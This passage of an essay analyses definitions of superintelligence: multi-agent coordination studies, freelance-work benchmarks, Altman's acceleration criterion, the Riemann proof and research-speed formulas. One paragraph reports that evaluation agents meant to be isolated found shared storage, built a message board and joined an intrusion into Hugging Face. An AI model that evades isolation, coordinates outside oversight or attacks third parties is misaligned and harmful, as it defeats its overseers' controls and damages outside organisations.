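The paper's definition of superintelligence also varies. The regimes above require ASI to have coordination above 1, whereas the general version of the model requires it to surpass every mix of human capabilities, including coordination. The best human coordinator has 0.97, so an AI with skills of 12 and coordination of 0.98 would be superintelligent under the general definition but only supercompetent under the stricter one. Such an AI would work best in firms of about 86 copies, and might never run a single organisation the size of a large corporation. The stricter definition therefore suits the organisation criterion better, at least for large organisations.

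### What the results depend on

Imas, Koh and Legg say several times that these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They call the output formula "a little 'ad hoc'". Different results depend on different assumptions.

Mosaic intelligence depends on measuring competence with the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would have a competence of (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, the same as the balanced team, and combining specialists would bring no gain. The harmonic mean is reasonable where poor work on one task ruins the product, but less so where a customer would still buy excellent code with bad documentation.

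The result that better skills don't make firms larger follows from the general model's assumption that competence raises productivity by the same proportion at every firm size. In real firms, the gain may depend on size. A more capable engineer, for instance, needs fewer meetings and writes instructions that other people can follow.

The best firm size is very sensitive to coordination, and the example isn't calibrated to real firms. Its human firms work best with six or seven people. For 100,000 people to be the best size, average coordination would have to be about 0.99998. At 0.999, the best size would be 1,749. Real corporations with 100,000 people exist because departments, contracts and routines provide much of their coordination. In the model, coordination is only an average of what the members bring, so a better organisation chart cannot improve it.

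The giant AI firm needs a coordination value that stays above 1 however many copies join, and a market with room for all its output. Imas and his co-authors say regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such a firm in practice.

The employment results depend on the cost of a copy. In the supercompetent case, if that cost fell from 1 to about 0.64, AI teams would undercut human specialists even at the lowest wage people accept. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, and at that rate that drop would take about four months.

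Even so, the general distinction between how good a group's members are and how they work together holds. Both affect the group's output, and a test of one agent cannot measure how agents work together. The specific numbers, including the threshold at 1, deserve very little confidence.

### How well AI agents work together

AI may well coordinate better than people. Human colleagues have limited attention, lose detail when they hand work over, and have their own careers to look after. Imas, Koh and Legg point out that copies of one AI model can pass on their complete working state, such as an entire codebase, and can pursue a common objective. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AGI agents might coordinate through markets or under central direction, and that the better method may depend on the situation.

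So far the evidence is much less favourable. Imas, Koh and Legg cite early experiments by Ord (2026), in which the output of AI teams grew with team size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. This exponent corresponds to coordination in the model. Doubling the number of agents would then raise output by only 39% to 60%, and the best team size under the example's formula would be two to five agents. The estimate leaves out speed, which is often the main reason for using many agents. A client may be willing to pay for ten agents to finish in a day what one agent would finish in a week.

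In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven software frameworks in which several agents built on large language models (LLMs) work on a task together. Six expert annotators reviewed records of over 200 tasks. The systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the framework. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into fourteen types under three headings: poor system design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as lost messages or conflicting aims; and inadequate checking of the result.

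These rates describe the models of early 2025. A failure rate of 87% does not mean that coordination caused 87% of tasks to fail, since a single agent might also have failed at many of them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a single failure can have several labels because several causes often interact. Cemri and colleagues' more durable claim, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), is that better base models will not remove all these failures, because an organisation of sophisticated individuals can still fail if its structure is flawed. If that is right, coordination is partly a property of the structure, and the model's average over members does not capture it.

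*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, a comparison that failure rates alone don't provide. In independent teams, the agents don't communicate, and a program joins their answers together. Centralised teams have an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, decentralised teams debate among themselves, and hybrid teams do some of both. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget.

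The effect of using a team instead of a single agent varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a centralised team scored 0.631 against 0.349 for a single agent, an 80.8% improvement. Its agents could look into different parts of a question at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, but only the third agent's work was necessary. Differences on everyday office tasks were small, and on software engineering the teams did 2% to 15% worse.

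Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If that still holds for future models, better models will make teams less useful on any given benchmark, though harder tasks may restore the advantage. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is a rough guide at best.

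In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. *Organizing Intelligence* cites the study as showing that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the records of each run.

A more basic problem with using the study as evidence about organisations is that Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing power among the agents, so each member of a team had less than an agent working alone. A company doesn't shorten its employees' working day when it hires another person. To estimate coordination in the model's sense, a test would have to add copies while keeping the computing power per copy constant, as Imas, Koh and Legg recommend for future benchmarks. The 70% loss is good evidence that splitting up a sequential task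 is wasteful, but weak evidence about what a hundred agents could do if each had ample computing power.

Reviews from 2026 report similar results to the older studies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several papers in which the gains from adding agents level off or reverse, and mentions redundant work, lack of diversity and the overhead of coordination as explanations. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Xu and colleagues found this year that single agents with the same tools often match or beat teams at much lower cost. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents. He also said that agents trained together easily end up working independently instead of dividing up the work.

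However, in July 2026 AI agents coordinated on a far larger scale than in the laboratory studies, without anyone organising them. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and improvised a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas, Koh and Legg treat this as a breakdown, since the agents acted on false shared beliefs about how the test would grade them instead of doing their assigned task. Still, agents that can divide up an attack can presumably divide up other work. An organisation also needs its members to be directed towards an aim that someone has given them, and these agents lacked that direction.

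### Whole projects and whole businesses

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, who also supplied the work they had delivered to clients. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, audio and data analysis. They took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

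When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, which *Remote Labor Index* (2025) described as close to the floor. By July 2026 the best rate was 16.1% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5's score covers 218 of the 240 projects, and would still be 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22.

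A sixfold rise in nine months is fast, but the agent still scores only 16.1%, so a business that relied on it would have to find and redo about five projects in every six. Freelancers mostly work alone, so the index measures competence but very little coordination. The model's supercompetent AI would score close to 100% and could still be bad at running a company.

Models score higher on tests of shorter pieces of work. On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers 44 occupations, frontier models tied with or beat experienced professionals on 48% to 71% of well-defined deliverables. On Mercor's expert tasks, models reached 67% when one answer was enough but only 24% on workflows with several steps. *Organizing Intelligence* reports both results, which come from different models and dates and so are only loosely comparable. As with the RLI, though, scores are lower when more of the job is included.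 Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a Mercor benchmark called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

TheAgentCompany moves closer to an organisation by placing agents in a simulated software company. Kim and colleagues cite an early result in which agents completed 30% of tasks without human help. But the agents were doing the jobs of individual employees in a company the researchers had already designed.

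In two tests from 2025, an AI ran a business. In Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. In Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. Imas, Koh and Legg summarise both as showing that performance gets worse over long periods unless the agent has substantial scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, records and reminders. Human managers also rely on a good deal of scaffolding, such as accounts and calendars, so needing it doesn't disqualify an AI. It matters more who builds the scaffolding and who notices when it stops working. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human attendants, is a later and harder test of the same kind, but one shop is a very small sample.

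The best counterexample to the discouraging studies of teamwork is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. One engineer ported it in July 2026 with about fifty agent workflows. That is an unusual number for one person to manage on any project, and it would be hard to explain if groups of agents always got in each other's way.

A port is also close to ideal work for such a group. The old program already defines what the new one has to do, the code divides into files and modules, and anyone can compare how the two versions behave. The financial tasks on which Kim and colleagues' teams did well also divided easily, and the centralised teams that did best had an orchestrator to check the work. The port is therefore better evidence that agents can do a department's work on a well-specified project than that they can replace the department, since someone still had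 to decide that Bun needed porting.

Economic data might eventually settle more than such cases can. *Organizing Intelligence* cites a study by Kim and Koning (2026) in which start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, and interprets this as a sign of high competence combined with limited coordination. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because firm size in the paper's model includes AI copies as well as people, and a start-up with fewer employees may be running thousands of agents. Imas, Koh and Legg themselves ask for data that count both.

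### Work that the tests leave out

In all of these tests, a person chose the goal. The RLI starts from a client's written brief, Kim and colleagues' benchmarks have a correct outcome fixed in advance, and one engineer directed the Bun port. Shop-running agents have more freedom, since they decide what to stock and what to charge, but they don't choose whether to run a shop. Organisations regularly have to choose between goals or give one up. For example, a company may close a profitable product line because it distracts from a better one, and no benchmark has a predetermined correct answer for that kind of decision.

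Accountability is also missing, and it has two parts. Inside an organisation, someone has to find out what went wrong and fix it. A test could measure this ability, but the RLI does not, because it excludes direct contact with clients and long-term evaluation. It therefore does not cover complaints that clients make months after receiving the work. Outside the organisation, customers and courts need someone they can hold responsible. Making a model more skilled does not meet this need, because the law determines who can be held responsible.

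The same goes for legal standing. Andon Labs, not its agent Luna, signed the lease for its shop. The question doesn't arise in a simulated business, because its suppliers can't sue. Under a capability definition, lacking legal standing shouldn't count against an AI, just as needing the signatures of a board that approves everything shouldn't. Under an effect definition, it would matter a great deal, because it limits what the AI can do in practice.

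Continuity over years is the hardest omission to fix in tests such as the Remote Labor Index (RLI), whose average project took a person 28.9 hours. A hospital or an insurer has to keep its promises for decades, through changes of staff, suppliers and law. Much of the knowledge that makes this possible is in records and habits that outlast any employee. An AI organisation would face something like staff turnover each time its owner replaced the underlying model, because the new model would have to meet commitments made under the old one. Faster thinking doesn't help much with testing continuity, because a simulation can cover ten years of trading in a day but includes only the customers and crises that its designers thought of.

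## The acceleration criterion and its hard cases

The acceleration criterion judges an AI system by how much faster science and technology advance because people use it, not by whether it can hold a lease or keep a promise for decades. Sam Altman gave the best-known version in a December 2024 interview with The Free Press. He said it would feel to him as if superintelligence had arrived if the world's rate of scientific progress "tripled, maybe even like 10x", so that each year brought the discoveries people used to expect in ten, and if each year's progress then compounded on the last. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024) prints the full statement. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* identifies the interview as an episode of the podcast *Honestly with Bari Weiss*, and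 Fortune (2024) dates its release to December 19.

In September 2025 Altman gave a different test. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that in another couple of years it would become very plausible for AI to make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

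The Free Press test concerns how fast science advances, while the Die Welt test concerns whether AI makes discoveries that people never could, and AI could pass one without passing the other. If AI took over the literature searches, statistics and routine experiments of every laboratory, and scientists finished three projects in the time that one used to take, science would go three times as fast, although people would eventually have reached every result without help. An AI that proved one theorem per decade that no person could ever have proved, and did nothing else, would pass the Die Welt test but have almost no effect on the overall rate.

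### Three readings of the rate

Altman's sentence about the rate can mean at least three things. Science might settle at three times its earlier pace, so a decade's progress takes 3.3 years, or at ten times that pace, so it takes one year. Or the pace might keep rising, because each year's discoveries speed up the next year's. The table gives the progress under each reading, in years at the old pace. The growth rates in the last two rows are invented.

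| Reading | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threefold rate | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Constant tenfold rate | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Tenfold rate that rises by 10% a year | 10 | 33 | 159 |
| Threefold rate that triples every year | 3 | 39 | 88,572 |

The readings differ greatly after ten years, but one year of data can't distinguish a constant rate from a rising one. The last row can't describe a real decade, since nobody can say what 88,572 years of progress would consist of. A rising rate has to level off at some point, and Altman didn't say where.

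The word "compounded" leaves unclear which reading he meant. It may mean only that each discovery builds on earlier ones, as in ordinary science, in which case a constant tenfold rate would be enough. His phrase "every year" implies that a single good year would not be enough, but it doesn't specify how many would be.

The baseline also needs a date, because Altman compared the new pace with what people "used to expect", and expectations change. If the pace of science rose by half every two years, it would be 7.6 times the original after a decade, but never more than 1.5 times what it had been two years before. People who kept updating their expectations might never notice a tenfold rise.

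If the criterion doesn't specify how much AI must accelerate research, current AI already meets it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from November 2026, states that AI "is already accelerating scientific discovery" but treats superintelligence as still to come. OpenAI therefore needs a multiple, or some other test, to distinguish superintelligence from current AI, and the post gives no multiple.

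### Discovering alone and helping people discover

BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports two remarks by Altman on how AI could contribute to science. At a conference in June 2025, he bet that in 2026 agents would start to help people discover new knowledge in some limited cases. He said an agent might later "go discover new science", which would be "a significant moment in the world". In November 2025 OpenAI included both possibilities when it wrote of AI that discovers new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective". It expected very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

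The acceleration criterion does not distinguish between an AI that runs its own research programme and an assistant that only removes drudgery. The first could triple the rate of science, and perhaps the second could too, though it might be no cleverer than a good research student.

An earlier, related criterion does make the distinction. In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) defined it as AI, either one system or a collection of them, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

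PASTA is a capability definition, because it depends on which activities AI can take over. Karnofsky argued that PASTA would lead to a dramatic acceleration. He later identified the most vulnerable step in that argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he considered the possibility that AI could automate only 99% of what scientific advancement needs. Such a system would fall short of PASTA however much it accelerated research, but it could still meet Altman's criterion if people did the remaining 1% quickly enough.

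In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI-enabled biology and medicine would compress the progress human biologists would otherwise make over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He called the result the "compressed 21st century". If 50 years of progress takes 5 years and 100 years takes 10, the acceleration is tenfold. Pairing the figures the other way gives a range from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

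Amodei's claim is narrower than Altman's because his figures apply only to biology and medicine. It is also a forecast of what "powerful AI" would do, and he defined that term separately, by abilities such as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. If biology went only twice as fast, his forecast would be wrong, but the AI would still be powerful by his definition. Under Altman's criterion, the same result would mean that superintelligence had not arrived.

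AI R&D, the research that produces better AI, is only a small part of science. An AI that made AI R&D ten times as fast but left other fields unchanged would fail Altman's test, at least at first, because he spoke of progress "in the world as a whole". It might pass later if the better AI systems sped up other fields, but fields are unlikely to speed up together. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion piece, points out that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond, so a tenfold speedup in mathematics is weak evidence of a tenfold speedup in medicine.

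### Discoveries that humans cannot make on their own

A test of Altman's Die Welt criterion came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organisations, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day.

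It was certainly larger than the "very small" discoveries that OpenAI had expected for 2026. It is much less clear that humans could not have made it on their own.

The first difficulty is deciding who made the discovery. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces part of Alpöge's account of the proof. He chose to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right situation in which to imitate that setting. He wrote that Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". On this account, the proof is a strong example of AI amplifying a mathematician, but it is doubtful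 that it shows AI discovering something alone.

The second difficulty is the word "cannot". Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked for almost twelve years without AI on a proof of a more general statement. The draft is incomplete, and page 522 contains a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called the proof credible and without major gaps. But several people soon used AI to find potential problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

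If Masullo's method works, a person could have proved the hypothesis alone, perhaps within the additional year or so of work he had planned. If it fails, someone might still have found another method, because no one can show that humans would never have proved a given theorem.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced in September 2026, raises the same difficulty. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. One of the rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI had used the same route as he and Alpöge. Their progress suggests that OpenAI's agents brought the result forward by less than its fame implies. But Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI tools, so their progress doesn't show that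 unaided people would have succeeded.

Read literally, the Die Welt criterion is also too easy to meet, because microscopes and ordinary computers already meet it. Nobody could have discovered bacteria without a microscope. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could reasonably check by hand. Altman did say that AI would "make" the discoveries, whereas a microscope only lets a person make them. That distinction is fair when either the person or the machine does nearly all the work, but it is harder to apply to Alpöge's case, where both did essential work.

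A more workable version of the criterion would require discoveries that experts had seriously attempted for a long time without success, and for which AI did most of the difficult reasoning. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably pass. But the AI that produced it might be superhuman only in mathematics, so this version still wouldn't test the breadth that superintelligence requires.

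### Hard cases for the rate

A program that speeds up only one field, as AlphaFold does for part of biology, could meet the rate criterion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field accounts for 2% of all scientific progress and a program makes it 101 times as fast. If total progress is a simple sum, the field now contributes 202% of the old total and the rest of science still contributes 98%, so world science has tripled. The program would meet Altman's criterion but be useless outside its field. Requiring acceleration in most fields would exclude this program, but not a large enough collection of similar ones.

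Computers are a harder case because they are useful almost everywhere. Climate modelling and genomics would hardly exist in their present form without them, so in those fields computers may well have multiplied the rate of discovery by more than ten. They still don't qualify as superintelligent, because they calculate quickly but can't do most of the other things a scientist does. Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, excludes them for a different reason, which is that superintelligence is a qualitative leap and not faster calculation alone. That reason is inadequate because Bostrom's speed superintelligence differs from a human mind only in speed.

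A defender of the criterion could count only acceleration that comes from machines doing the thinking, but what people regard as thinking has changed before. "Computer" was once the job title of people who did calculations for astronomers and engineers, which required training and care. If people stop regarding an activity as thinking once a machine does it well, this version of the criterion will keep excluding the latest machines.

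Next, suppose that governments triple the number of scientists. If each scientist remains as productive as before, the rate of discovery triples, which reaches Altman's lower figure even if the new scientists are no cleverer than the old ones. The criterion excludes this case because no AI is involved, but an owner could also triple the research workforce by running copies of an AI that is only as good as an average scientist. Science might then go three times as fast. The copies together might still qualify as a collective superintelligence, but tripling the rate of science doesn't establish that.

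The last case, a vastly capable system that nobody may use, is a problem for any definition based on a system's effects. If a court orders a laboratory to keep such a system switched off, the system fails the criterion, but it may pass a few years after the order is lifted, with no change to its software. In a milder case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety work.

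A system that people may use freely can also fail the acceleration criterion. News India Times gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which the physicists at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified that the bomb required scientists but that scientists alone could not have produced it. These figures measure cost rather than time, so they don't show how much sooner better physicists would have finished. But the case makes it plausible that a superintelligence without factories or laboratories would change the rate of discovery rather little. A superintelligence could also run out of discoveries. If it solved most of the important problems within twenty years, the rate would then fall, and it would no longer count as superintelligent by this criterion.

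Acceleration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for superior intelligence. The computer and the army of average researchers speed up science without being superior in intelligence, while the locked-away system is superior but has no effect on science. Acceleration can still be good evidence of superior intelligence. If discovery went ten times as fast across most fields, with the same number of people and much the same instruments, the change would be hard to explain without very capable AI.

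### The defender's reply

A defender of the acceleration criterion can accept all these cases and reply that people don't care about superior intelligence for its own sake. A patient who wants a cure doesn't benefit from a brilliant system that the laboratory isn't allowed to use. If many mediocre programs find the cure, it doesn't matter to the patient that none of them is superintelligent. On this view, the older definitions measure intelligence, which is worth discussing because of its results, while the acceleration criterion measures those results. Altman's own words fit this interpretation, because both times he described what would *feel* like superintelligence, which is closer to naming a sign of its arrival than to defining it.

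The reply is persuasive about benefits but much less so about danger. Someone could steal the locked-away system, or it could act against its owners, and its abilities would then matter even though it had never contributed to science. People also care about effects other than discovery. An AI that out-argued every politician, or ran most of the economy, might change the world more than a tenfold increase in publications would, without changing the pace of science.

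A conditional version of the criterion would handle the locked-away system better. It would count a system as superintelligent if the system would multiply the rate of discovery when scientists had free access to it and a specified amount of equipment. This version defines superintelligence by capability, so nobody has to wait for the whole world to use the system before testing it. A laboratory could run a test by giving the AI to a random half of its research groups for a year and comparing the two halves. However, the army of average researchers would still pass, and a trial in one laboratory would miss effects that appear only when everyone uses the system.

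### Measuring the rate of science

Every version of the rate criterion needs a measure of scientific progress, but no standard measure exists. The usual measures can give very different results for a single discovery, as with the Riemann proof.

By the end of November 2026 the result had added nothing to the number of published papers, because Alpöge had released only Lean code and a short note. It will not add a patent either, since patent offices don't grant them for theorems. Its effect on productivity, the output that an economy gets from its workers and equipment, was zero and may stay close to zero for decades. Yet experts gave it the highest rating available. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, called it "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times.

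Papers are easy to count, but AI makes them easy to produce. A system that wrote three times as many papers without any new ideas would triple the count. Even when results are correct, it is hard to judge how much progress they represent. Alpöge's argument runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Masullo's draft to under 1,000, but this difference in length doesn't mean that Alpöge made sixty times as much progress.

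Patents are closer to technology, but companies also file them to block or bargain with competitors, so the number of patents can change when the law changes, even if the rate of invention doesn't.

Productivity growth measures something people care about, but it comes late and has causes other than research. A poor country can become more productive for years by adopting machines invented elsewhere. It is also unclear what tripling the rate of science would mean on this measure. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, an economy becomes about 10% more productive over a decade. At 3% a year the gain would be 34%, and at 10% a year it would be 159%. Several economies have reached the threefold rate of 3% a year without superintelligence.

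Expert judgement can take account of importance, which the other measures miss, but it depends on what the experts value. Mathematicians had already built a large body of work that assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so proving it made that work secure without changing most of its conclusions. New methods are often the more valuable part of a proof, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford noted that no human yet fully understood this proof. An expert who values certainty would therefore rate it much higher today than one who values understanding, though the second might raise their rating once someone finds a readable version.

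Counting only landmark discoveries excludes the many minor papers, but it leaves too few discoveries to measure a rate reliably. In the 25 years after the Clay Institute set its seven Millennium Prize Problems, mathematicians officially solved one. If both AI claims of 2026 hold up, that year's two solutions would be fifty times the earlier annual rate. Under the institute's rules, the count for 2026 would still be zero, because a solution must be published and then survive at least two years of scrutiny.

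Another approach is to compare when a discovery arrives with when people expected it. According to thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, remarked that a week before Alpöge's announcement forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035. By that comparison the proof came about nine years early. But the forecasters presumably expected AI to help, so 2035 is not an estimate of when people would have solved it without AI. Masullo's plans suggest that AI brought the proof forward by only about a year, if his method works. The acceleration criterion depends on how much sooner a discovery comes than it would have without AI. For the most closely studied discovery of 2026, estimates of this already differ by a factor of nine.

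## From research ability to research speed

An AI system could outperform every scientist at the thinking that research requires and still make science only two or three times as fast. Research also involves growing cells, building instruments and recruiting patients, and faster thinking may not shorten any of these steps. More thinking tends to bring diminishing returns, too. People who expect AI to compress a century of science into a decade know about both effects but expect AI's growth to outweigh them.

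### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share p of a research project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take a year, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p years and the faster part takes p/s years. The whole project speeds up by:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. The same calculation applies to research. A hypothetical biology project might take ten months, with eight months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and two months of waiting for cells to grow. An AI that did the eight months of work ten times as fast would cut the project to 2.8 months, a speedup of 3.6 times. An AI that did it a hundred times as fast would cut the project to just under 2.1 months, a speedup of 4.8 times. However fast the AI is, the project can't take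 less than two months unless someone changes the experiment.

The table gives the speedup of the whole for other values.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Even with unlimited s, AI must speed up at least two-thirds of the work (p = 2/3) to triple the rate of science, the lower of Altman's two figures, and at least 90% (p = 0.9) to raise it tenfold. If AI does its share only ten times as fast (s = 10), tripling the rate requires a share of about 74%, and a tenfold increase requires AI to speed up all of the work.

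AlphaFold is an example of a very large s on one step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one. Drug development has not become 80 times as fast, because AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape. Researchers still need experiments to study other properties that determine whether a drug works, and then they need to run trials in patients.

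The formula assumes that the steps and their shares stay fixed, but real laboratories would change both. If planning and analysis took almost no time, the biologists in the example might run one well-designed experiment instead of two, which would halve the waiting time to a month and raise the limit from five to ten. But an AI could also create a new queue, for example by proposing a thousand promising drugs to a laboratory that can test only ten.

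The formula also describes how long one project takes, which isn't quite the same as the rate of science. A biologist can start another project while cells grow, so a laboratory with spare incubators could produce results faster than the formula predicts. Running projects in parallel doesn't help if the slow step uses something scarce, such as time on a large telescope.

### Returns to research effort

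Even in a field with no slow steps, the rate of progress may grow by less than research effort does. Economists often assume that the rate is proportional to effort raised to a power, λ. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. When λ is 1/3, tripling the rate takes 27 times the effort (3³), and a tenfold rate takes 1,000 times (10³). In that case, an owner who ran enough average AI scientists to triple the world's research workforce would raise the rate by only 44%.

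One cause is duplication. The more people work on a subject at the same time, the more likely they are to repeat each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75. With that value, tripling the rate takes 4.3 times the effort, and increasing it tenfold takes about 21.5 times the effort. They cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5, so 1/3 is a pessimistic value for the economy as a whole, though it may be about right for some fields.

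It is unclear whether λ would be higher or lower for AI than for human researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, attribute around half of the apparent duplication effect to a fall in researchers' average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI don't become less able as their number grows, so λ could be higher for AI. But copies with the same training may be more likely than people to have the same idea, which would lower it.

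Diminishing returns also build up over time, because researchers find the easier ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers with the progress they made. To keep doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the result as a roughly twentyfold rise in the effective number of researchers between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

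Any definition that requires a high rate of discovery to last is hard to meet. A single jump in effort raises the rate for a while, but the rate then falls as the remaining ideas get harder to find. AI research effort has to keep growing to keep science at ten times its old pace.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it will grow more than enough. Their model combines both kinds of diminishing returns in one equation, where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant:

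growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

They set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate for the same effort to about a fifth.

On their default path, research effort grows by 4% a year. Technology then improves by λ × 4% ÷ β, which is 1.25% a year. A century in a decade requires ten times that rate, and the calculation has two parts:

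1. To reach the tenfold rate at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To stay there while ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual growth. Over ten years that is a factor of about 29.

Multiplying the two gives about 620. If effort grows steadily, with no initial jump, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double about once a year, which is roughly a thousandfold increase over the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a higher requirement of about 2,700-fold.

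Either requirement is small compared with the growth they expect from AI. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. In 2025 they estimated that AI companies could run a model of fixed ability about ten times more efficiently each year, and that the computing power available to run models grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Together these would support about 25 times as many AI researchers each year.

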